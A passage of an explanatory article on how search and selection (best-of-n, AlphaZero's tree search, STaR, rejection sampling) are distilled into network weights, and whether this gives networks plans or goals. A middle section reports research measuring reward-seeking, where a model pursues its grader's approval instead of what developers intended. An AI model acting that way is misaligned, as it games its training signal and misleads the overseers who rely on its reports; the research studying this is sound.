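# Training networks on the results of search and selection: does the preference move into the weights?

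## What does it mean for a preference to sit in the decoder or in the network?

A neural network that writes text or plays a board game produces probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, or one for each legal move. A separate procedure uses those probabilities to choose the text or the move. Engineers can often get better results from the same network by using a more elaborate procedure, such as one that searches through possible continuations of a game, or one that draws several answers to a question, scores them and keeps the best.

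Several well-known methods also train the network to directly produce the kinds of outputs that the search or scoring selected. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, trains its network on the results of its own search. Developers of language models similarly train them on answers that a scorer has picked out. In each case, something outside the network favoured some outputs over others, and after training the network favours them too. The network may have acquired a goal of its own, or only a set of habits that happened to pass the selection.

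### Network, decoder and scorer

A *policy* is a network's probability distribution over next moves, tokens or whole answers, given the situation. The *decoder* is the procedure outside the network that turns the policy into an output. The simplest decoder draws one token at a time at random, in proportion to the probabilities. More elaborate decoders use a *scorer*, anything that ranks candidate outputs, such as the result of a game, an answer key, a set of tests for a computer program, or a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people will like).

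The answers a user sees depend on both the policy and the decoder. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) treats a frozen language model (one whose weights no longer change) and fixed decoding settings as together defining one distribution over complete answers.

Some decoders use the scorer to choose among finished answers, and others apply it to each token during generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual token-level rule, which multiplies the network's probability for each candidate token by exp(w·r) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the scorer's rating of the text up to and including that token, and w is an adjustable weight. At w = 0 the factor is 1 for every token, so the network's original probabilities are unchanged. The network itself is the same at every value of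 w.

### Three answers and four draws

Suppose a network can give three answers to a question: A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. An outside scorer ranks C highest, then B, then A. The decoder draws four answers independently and returns the highest-scoring one. This is *best-of-n* selection with n = 4.

The decoder returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability 0.6^4 = 0.130. It returns C if at least one draw is C. All four draws miss C with probability 0.9^4 = 0.656, so the decoder returns C with probability 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.344. Otherwise it returns B, with probability 0.9^4 − 0.6^4 = 0.527. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general formula. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns answer y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores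 no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

The most common output is now B, although the scorer ranks C highest. The scorer can only select from the network's samples, and four draws include no C about two-thirds of the time. If the network gave C a probability of zero, C would never be output, however highly the scorer ranked it. The preference in the outputs therefore depends on both the network and the scorer.

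Take the scorer away, draw a single answer, and A is back at 0.6. The lean towards C belonged to the decoder.

Suppose we run best-of-4 on the question many times and train the network to imitate the winners. This is *distillation*, which means training a network to produce directly what a slower procedure, such as search or selection, produced. If the training works perfectly, one draw from the new network has the same distribution as best-of-4 had, even though the system no longer has a scorer.

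| Answer | Original network, one draw | Original network, best-of-4 | Trained network, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.344 | 0.344 |

(The rounded figures in the last two columns add up to 1.001.) A developer can then run best-of-4 on the trained network and repeat the cycle, which pushes the distribution further in the same direction.

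The practical reason to move a preference into the network is to save compute when generating answers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) explain in *BOND* that best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged but takes about n times as much compute per answer, whereas a network trained to reproduce the results of the selection needs only one sample. Google DeepMind used their method on models whose weights it released publicly, including Gemma 1.1. Anyone who runs such a model gets the effect of the selection without running the reward model.

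*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution q and an old one p, it is the average of log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions are 0 nats apart. For best-of-4 in the example the sum is

0.130·log(0.130/0.6) + 0.527·log(0.527/0.3) + 0.344·log(0.344/0.1) ≈ 0.52 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4. The same measure can be used to tell whether a preference sits in the decoder or in the network. While the scorer stays outside the network, the system's outputs have moved 0.52 nats and the network's own policy has moved 0. After perfect distillation, the policy itself has moved 0.52 nats, so in this narrow sense a preference can certainly move into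 the weights.

Where a preference sits affects how easily people can oversee the system. An operator can read an answer key or a test suite line by line, edit it, or switch it off and compare the outputs with and without it. A reward model is harder to read because it is itself a network, but an operator can still switch it off. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a small reward model that attaches to a larger network at inference time and requires no change to it. Once the preference is in the weights, there is no separate part to switch off. How much that should worry anyone depends on which kind of preference has moved, and there are at least three kinds.

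### A lean, a plan or a goal

On the weakest reading, a preference is a lean in a system's outputs that an observer can describe as favouring some outcomes, whatever produces it inside. This is called a *revealed preference*, a term from economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. To show a revealed preference, an experimenter only has to offer choices and count the results. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports such a count for 20 language models, which had to carry out the tasks they picked. The models showed stable leanings, including an aversion to tedious work. The trained A/B/C network meets this definition easily, since it now gives C 34% of the time, up from 10%.

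A more demanding reading is that the network plans. *Learned look-ahead* is an internal representation of future moves that causally affects the network's present choice. Researchers cannot establish it by counting outputs, so they have to look inside the network. They can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a fact from the network's internal activity. They can also use activation patching, which overwrites part of that activity with activity from a different input and checks whether the output changes. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a probe can detect representations compatible with planning, but only patching can show that the network uses them. This caution seems right. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may find a signal about future options because the network encodes the layout of its environment, or because the probe itself learned to reconstruct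 the fact.

Researchers have both kinds of evidence for one network, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report that their probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. They also found that activity on certain squares of future moves had an unusually large causal effect on Leela's current move.

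The most demanding reading is that the network has a *goal*, which means that it changes its behaviour when its beliefs about how to bring about some outcome change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises a similar idea, counting a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe stops the water as well as a valve does, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually there will run left once it learns that the cheese has moved. To show that a network has a goal, we would therefore need to see its behaviour change after its beliefs change, in a way that serves the outcome.

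*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a small example using the language model GPT-4. A user who fears a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin, and the model replies that the user must call for emergency help and should not self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, the model recommends the aspirin. The paper infers that GPT-4 intended to get the ambulance there. But one exchange is weak evidence, because a network that had only learned a lot of first-aid advice might well give the same two replies.

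Kenton and colleagues make an argument about agents that bears directly on distilled networks. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, though its designers would have built a different one had they known. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, they say that in reinforcement learning the training process adapts by strengthening whatever earned reward, while the frozen policy generally does not adapt.

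The same thing happens in the A/B/C example. Suppose that A, B and C are computer programs, that the scorer ranks them by running them, and that C wins because it is the fastest on the current machine. The operator then switches to a new machine on which A is fastest. Best-of-4 with the original network and the live scorer returns A 97% of the time from the first day. The distilled network still produces C 34% of the time, because distillation copied the tendency to produce C but not the scorer that runs the programs.

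A large language model complicates this picture because it can read about the new machine in its prompt and may adjust its answer without any change to its weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so, and what outcome it aims for. Researchers also disagree about whether to describe these models in terms of goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that large language models can be understood as predictors, which choose each output because it is the most likely continuation, not because of what it would bring about.

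### Why the lean does not settle the rest

A lookup table with the entries 0.130, 0.527 and 0.344 would match the trained network's outputs exactly. The table doesn't represent future moves or have beliefs that anyone could change, so the network's 34% for C is no evidence that it plans or has a goal.

A network may also plan without its plan deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned priors, roughly its default estimates of which moves are good, can override its look-ahead. Planning does not imply a goal in the sense above either, since a network that anticipates its opponent's replies may have no way to register that the rules for winning have changed.

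Human choices raise the same difficulty. Guala's *Preferences* describes two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. An observer who counts visits records the same choice for both men, although their preferences are opposite. To distinguish them, the observer would have to tell Tony that Vesuvio is open and see where he goes.

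*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this remedy to language models. A *grader* is a scorer that marks a model's work during training. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same way as one that pursues what the developers intended, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tune two copies of a model on made-up documents that imply opposite grader preferences, and compare what the copies do on the same task. The size of the difference measures *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers stress that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward.

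Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also give direct evidence that a revealed preference can be coherent without working as a goal. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another. They fitted a ranking for each model in each domain, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking.

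Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The task left room for better work, because work the models produced when simply told to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. The test measured only writing quality, and the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. Still, the models ranked outcomes consistently when asked to choose, but did no better work when an outcome they ranked highly was at stake.

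## How is a tree search copied into a network?

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the network has already finished. A program that plays a board game can explore moves and the opponent's replies several moves ahead before choosing, because the rules determine the position each move leads to. The move it chooses is usually stronger than the one the network would have played without the search, so it is worth training the network to imitate it. In 2017, researchers at University College London and at DeepMind independently built training loops on this idea.

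### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named their loop *expert iteration*. Its *apprentice* is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. Its *expert* is a tree search that consults the apprentice many times before it recommends a move. One round runs as follows:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which produces a set of positions.
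2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it favours there.
3. A new apprentice trains on those records until its probabilities match them as closely as it can manage.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which gives a stronger expert for the next round.

The search procedure stays the same, so the expert improves only because a better network guides it. How much a round can gain depends on how far the expert is ahead of the current apprentice and how much of that lead the next apprentice copies.

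Anthony and colleagues tested the loop on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board made of hexagons. Their expert used *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which simulates possible continuations from the current position and visits promising moves more often. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far or that the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the search tree, it adds that position, estimates who is winning there, and updates the record of every move on the path. The simplest version makes this estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

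The apprentice can be trained to predict either the move the search chose or the share of visits that each move received. Anthony and colleagues compared these targets by training a network on each, using 100,000 searched positions. The two networks were about equally bad at predicting the search's chosen move, with error rates of 47.0% for the one trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the one trained on visit shares. But the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) This is probably because visit shares contain information about which mistakes matter. Confusing two moves that received 48% and 46% of the visits does little harm, while confusing two that received 95% and 1% probably loses the game.

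After training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network played about as well as the search it was copying, winning 87 of 162 games against it. One pass through the network now chose moves about as well as 10,000 simulations with random playouts.

The researchers then added the network to the search, as a bonus for moves to which it assigned a high probability. The combined player won 97% of its games against the original search, while doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%. Imitation had brought the network up to the level of the search, and adding the network then made the search stronger again. Over a longer run, later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds. The final search player won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. Newer versions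 of MoHex were stronger, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain them.

### AlphaZero's search rule and its two targets

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in which DeepMind's loop first appeared. Later that year, AlphaZero extended the method to other games, as described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability P(a) for each move a, and a value output v, which estimates whether the player to move will win.

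At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average of the network's value estimates for the positions that the search has reached through move a. N is the total number of visits so far to moves from this position, n(a) is the number of visits to a, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior probability from the network and few visits. It shrinks each time the search visits the move, so a move with a high prior probability and a low Q gets some visits early on and few later. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value output as the estimate, instead of playing a random game to the end as the Hex program does.

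For example, suppose A, B and C are the only legal moves, and the network gives them prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that c = 1 and that the moves' values in the search stay fixed at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 (in a real search they change as the tree grows). Under the rule, the first five visits go to C, A, C, B and A. After 18 visits, A has 4, B has 2 and C has 12, so C has received two-thirds of the visits despite having the lowest prior probability.

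These visit counts become the training target for the policy output. AlphaGo Zero turns them into probabilities by raising each count to a power, which sets how sharply the result favours the leader, and rescaling. It draws its move from those probabilities and plays on until the game ends. The result, z = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, becomes the target for the value output at every position that player faced. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

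(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a),

where π(a) is the search's probability for move a. (There is also a small penalty on large weights.) The first term is smallest when the value output predicts the result correctly. The second, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The improved network guides the next games, as in expert iteration.

The only outside judgement in this system is the rule that decides who won. It affects the value output directly, through z, and the policy output indirectly, because the value estimates affect Q, Q affects the visits, and the policy output learns to reproduce the visits. Leela Chess Zero uses the same two targets, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes.

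AlphaGo Zero began with random play and ran 1,600 simulations for each move. It played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### Why imitating visit counts improves the policy

Silver and colleagues called the search a "policy improvement operator" because the moves it recommends are usually much stronger than the network's own. The rule for choosing which moves to visit was a heuristic, and for several years nobody fully understood why it worked well. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the rule approximately solves a regularized policy optimization problem.

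Write π for the network's prior probabilities (it stood for the search's probabilities above) and q for the search's values. Grill and colleagues show that the visit shares track the probability distribution y that maximises

q·y − λ KL(π, y).

The first part, q·y, is the average value of a move drawn from y. Maximizing it alone would put all the probability on the move that looks best. The second part penalizes moving away from the prior, as measured by KL divergence, with weight λ. For AlphaZero's rule, λ = c√N / (N + number of legal moves), so the penalty weakens as the search runs longer and the values count for more.

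To find the maximum, note that the probabilities must add up to 1. At the best y, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot help, so q(a) + λπ(a)/y(a) must have the same value for every move. Call that value α. Rearranging gives

y(a) = λπ(a) / (α − q(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that every move has a prior above zero.

The proof that visits approach this y has two parts. First, AlphaZero's rule always picks the move for which an extra visit would raise the objective fastest. Second, the move it picks never has a visit share above its share in y. If y stayed constant during the search, each move's visit share would end up within (m − 1)/(m + N) of its share in y, where m is the number of legal moves. In practice y changes as the search revises its values, so the bound describes an idealised search.

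The 18 visits to A, B and C can be used to check this. With c = 1, λ is √18/21, or about 0.2, and solving for α gives 0.9315. For move A, y is then 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.9315 − 0.4) = 0.226. Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero, so the visit shares are 5/21, 3/21 and 13/21.

| Move | Prior π | Search value q | Exact solution y | Share after 18 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
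| A | 0.600 | 0.4 | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.143 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.635 | 0.619 |

The largest difference is 0.016, well inside the bound of 2/21, or 0.095.

Copying the visits should make the network better. Leaving the policy alone (y = π) gives a KL divergence of zero and a score of q·π. The best y must score at least as much after the KL penalty is subtracted, so q·y is at least q·π. In the example, the average value of a move rises from 0.48 to 0.73. A network that copied y perfectly would start its next search with a prior of 0.635 for C, and the same calculation with the same values would then raise C to about 0.88. This improvement depends on the search's values being roughly right. If the search overrates a move, the same steps will train the network to play it.

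The search's values affect the policy target only by reweighting the prior. The policy output is never trained on the numbers 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, or on the lines of play that produced them. Adding 0.05 to all three values would also raise α by 0.05, leaving the target unchanged. The target also depends heavily on the prior. If the network had started with 0.1 for A and 0.6 for C, the same search values would have given C about 0.86 instead of 0.635. The target therefore mixes the search's results with the network's existing preferences, and training the policy output on it can't separate the two.

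A finite search may never visit a move with a very small prior, and then it cannot discover that the move is good. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the prior at the current position so that any move may get a visit. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact solution y, which improved results most when the search ran few simulations.

(If the two distributions swap places inside the KL term, the solution becomes π(a)·exp(q(a)/λ), rescaled. This is the same exponential rule that some language-model decoders apply to each token. In the example it gives C 0.527.)

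The value output learns to predict who will win, so the trained weights do contain something like a scorer. But it only supplies an estimate. A player that picks the move with the highest policy probability doesn't use it, and a search needs code outside the network to turn the estimates into a move.

### How much of the search ends up in the network

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) splits each round of training into two operations. The search first produces an improved policy, and training then finds the closest policy that the network can represent. The second operation loses whatever the network cannot represent in a single pass. Researchers can measure how much is lost by having the network play without the search.

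AlphaGo Zero's network was much weaker without search. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the raw network, which played its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network would have almost no chance against the full program. Still, its rating was close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using search. The network had learned to play Go very well without explicit lookahead, but most of the program's superhuman margin still depended on search.

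More training can make up for less search. Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style players of many sizes on Hex and found that, on a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about fifteen times less compute during play at the same strength. As with distilling best-of-n, this reduction matters most for heavily used systems. Jones also found that strength rises with the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers saw similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

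In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and removed search from play altogether. This is *amortised optimisation*, which means learning to map problems directly to solutions found earlier, instead of searching afresh each time. They had the engine Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, with 50 milliseconds per move. That produced 15.3 billion ratings, the equivalent of 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the ratings. To play, the system uses the network to rate each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

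On the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster territory. Against other programs on the same site it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- People tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, and the network sometimes dithers when it is winning easily, because several moves all look like certain wins.
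- Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so ratings in the two groups may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs probably punish them more reliably.

The first problem was serious enough that the researchers added a workaround. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, they checked the moves with Stockfish and, if its ratings agreed, played the one it rated highest. The rating against people is therefore for a system that still used a little search.

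Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. The players that used only a value output had to try each legal move and compare the resulting positions.

| Program | Policy output only | Value output only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the same tournament, the searchless transformer had an Elo rating of 2,299, and the version of Stockfish that taught it had 2,711. All three systems lost between 400 and 700 points when they chose moves without search, using only the policy or the learned evaluations. In both self-play programs, the value output played better than the policy output. Perhaps this is because looking even one move ahead helps, but the comparison cannot separate that effect from the quality of the two outputs.

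Newer networks have since surpassed these results in playing strength. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a newer transformer for Leela, which learns from the visit distributions of earlier self-play searches and added more than 100 Elo points to the full engine. According to Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Leela's released version of it is the strongest chess network that plays without search. How strong that is in human terms remains unclear. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks, playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues note that this is the only reported match of its kind outside fast online games, and they avoid the word "grandmaster".

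Ratings from different pools of opponents are also inconsistent. When *CHSM8* (2026) measured DeepMind's searchless networks against Stockfish, the 270-million-parameter network scored 2,505 and a version half its size scored 2,584. In the original tournament, the larger network had been slightly ahead.

Search still adds a great deal of playing strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network trained through self-play was rated 1,658 using its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The returns diminish, since the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. The strongest chess engines all still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, though these are not on a scale comparable with the other ratings here.

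Part of the remaining gap may come from the training method rather than the size of the network. Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches between imitating a search and playing without one. First, the visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search afterwards. A sharp sacrifice, for example, may be right only for a player able to calculate the follow-up. Second, the training positions come from games played by the full search, and the weaker network soon reaches different kinds of positions when it plays on its own. The original expert iteration loop avoided the second problem because its apprentice generated the positions. Miłosz and colleagues instead fine-tuned the network on the results of its own searchless games.

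A network can absorb much of what a search finds, but how much depends on the search. In Hex, the network matched a search that relied on random playouts. In Go and chess, where the network itself guides the search, the network alone has remained far weaker than the search. These ratings don't show how the network produces its moves, including whether it looks ahead internally.

### Turning game searches into text

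A network that imitates visit counts learns which moves the search preferred, but it isn't given the reasons. A language model can learn from written explanations. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) converted records of game searches into short explanations and trained language models on them.

The researchers first trained an AlphaZero-style player for each of four small board games: Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and a hybrid called Tic-Tac-Chess. At each chosen position, the player ran 50 simulations, and the researchers saved the player's preferred move, the most-visited alternative, a likely reply from the opponent and the estimated values. A program then replayed these moves under the game's rules, discarded anything that failed to replay, and wrote up the rest as a plain-language comparison that ended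 with the chosen move. The values helped decide which comparisons to include, but the numbers did not appear in the text. A fifth of the training examples asked simpler questions about the board, such as whether a move was legal.

The main training method used two copies of the same model. The student copy received only the position and generated its own answer. The teacher copy, whose weights stayed fixed, also received the written explanation, which gave the search's reasons. At each token of the student's answer, training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

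For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training data contained no mathematics problems. Its win rate on 15 board games that it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. Training the model directly on the explanations raised the mathematics score only to 30.3 and the win rate only to 20%.

To test whether the search itself helped, Molfetta and colleagues ran a control that used the same training method but took its moves and explanations from a simple player with fixed, hand-written rules and no search.

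| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics average | Win rate on new games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1 | 15% |
| Trained on the rule-based player | 33.9 | 35% |
| Trained on search records | 36.6 | 45% |

The rule-based player accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points gained in win rate, so most of the improvement did not need a search. It may come from practice at reading a position carefully, or even from learning to give a final answer in the format that both kinds of training data and the tests required.

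The extra gain from search is also hard to interpret because the search records and the control differed in the kind of explanation as well as the quality of the player. The search records contained comparisons of moves and their consequences, while the control contained short justifications for a single move. A fairer control would pair equally detailed comparisons with a weak player's choices.

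Results for the other models are weaker evidence that the search improves mathematics. Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off scored 51.4 after training on search records and 51.0 after training on the rule-based player. With thinking switched on, training on search records barely changed its mathematics score but raised its win rate on new games from 53.7% to 62.7%, against 55.8% for the control. Llama-3.1-8B did equally well at games after either kind of training, and its mathematics average fell slightly after both. The win rates may also come from only a few games. For three of the four model settings, every win rate is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test of about 20 games. If so, the ten-point lead of search over rules for Qwen3-4B-Base is a difference of two wins.

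## How are a language model's selected answers turned into training data?

The rules of chess determine where each move leads, but no such rules exist for the sentences a language model writes when answering a mathematics question. Developers therefore usually replace the tree search with a simpler method. They sample many complete answers from the model, check each one, and train the model on those that pass. This is expert iteration with a filter as the expert, and developers often call it *rejection sampling* or filtered fine-tuning.

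### The Self-Taught Reasoner

The best-known early version is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built to teach a model to write out its reasoning before answering. They had large sets of questions with answers, but almost no written reasoning to train on. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten worked examples. One round runs as follows:

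1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, writes some reasoning and gives an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps this reasoning if it ends in the right answer, but deletes the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the question unaided.
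4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues repeat these steps until accuracy stops rising. They start each round from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. They added the third step, which they call *rationalization*, because the model otherwise learns nothing from the questions it fails and eventually stops solving new ones.

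They tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a five-option quiz about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| GPT-J, accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shown worked examples, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA when fine-tuned to answer directly. Hints helped most with adding long numbers, where a single round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. On GSM8K, hints supplied only 0.5% of the training questions and made little difference. The results showed that a model could improve by training on its own reasoning, though the scores are very low by current standards. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

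### What an answer key leaves unchecked

The program in step 2 compares final answers and ignores the reasoning. Guessing gets a five-option question right 20% of the time, and a simple trick such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question raises this to about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues found accepted reasoning that asserted, without explaining why, that the chosen option had the property the question asked for.

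When a filter keeps only correct answers, the amount of bad reasoning that gets through depends on how often such reasoning reaches the right answer by luck. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a simple model. A network reasons validly with probability α, and valid reasoning always gives the right answer. Invalid reasoning gives the right answer with probability ε. The filter therefore accepts a share α + ε(1 − α) of the answers. If α = 0.25 and ε = 0.2, as for a guess among five options, the filter accepts 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 of the answers, and 37.5% of those rest on bad reasoning, compared with 75% before filtering. If the answer is a number that is hard to guess, with ε = 0.01, the bad share falls to about 3%.

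The problem looks worse in real mathematics answers. Ye and colleagues had the language model Claude judge the reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In one response, the model explains how to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It starts by weighing the first two against the last two, which would not balance even if all four were genuine, but still gives the right answer, two weighings. The 26% figure depends on Claude's judgement, but it suggests that models can also reach right answers by luck when questions aren't multiple choice.

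Attempts to collect more accepted answers can also let in more faulty reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left hints out of their method because early experiments with hints produced many more solutions of this kind. The filter can also let through unwanted traits that don't affect the answer.

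Still, selecting on answers seems to improve reasoning on average. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The participants were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation higher. The study was small, and a convincing explanation may not be valid.

### Filtering as conditioning

Return to the network that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the scorer is now a test suite that accepts B and C and rejects A. Among the accepted samples, B will be three times as common as C, because the network produces it three times as often. The training data therefore follow the distribution 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. In general, if π(y) is the network's probability for answer y and p is the total probability of all acceptable answers, the accepted samples follow

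q(y) = π(y)/p for accepted answers, and 0 for rejected ones.

The accepted answers follow a distribution q, which is the network's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training examples as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough network, the best fit is q.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that conditioning on success multiplies every successful answer's probability by the same factor, 1/p. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is therefore −log p, or 0.92 nats in the example, where p = 0.4. A filter that accepts nearly every answer moves the network very little, while one that accepts one in a thousand moves it by 6.9 nats.

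A pass-or-fail filter also leaves the relative odds of accepted answers unchanged. C may be a much better program than B, but their ratio stays at three to one, whereas selection by rank would shift it. The scorer only separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, so any preference among the accepted answers comes from the network.

### Expectation-maximisation

If the network fitted q perfectly, it would never produce A again and would learn nothing from a second round on the same question. Singh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, explain why the loop works in practice, when each fit is only partial. They derive ReST-EM from *expectation-maximisation*, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is unobserved. ReST-EM treats the fact that an answer succeeded as observed and the answer itself as unobserved.

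The aim is to raise log p, the log-probability of producing an acceptable answer. Calculating p directly would require adding up the probabilities of every acceptable text, which is impractical. But p is at least the average of π(y)/q(y) over answers drawn from any distribution q that contains only accepted answers. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

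log p ≥ −KL(q, π).

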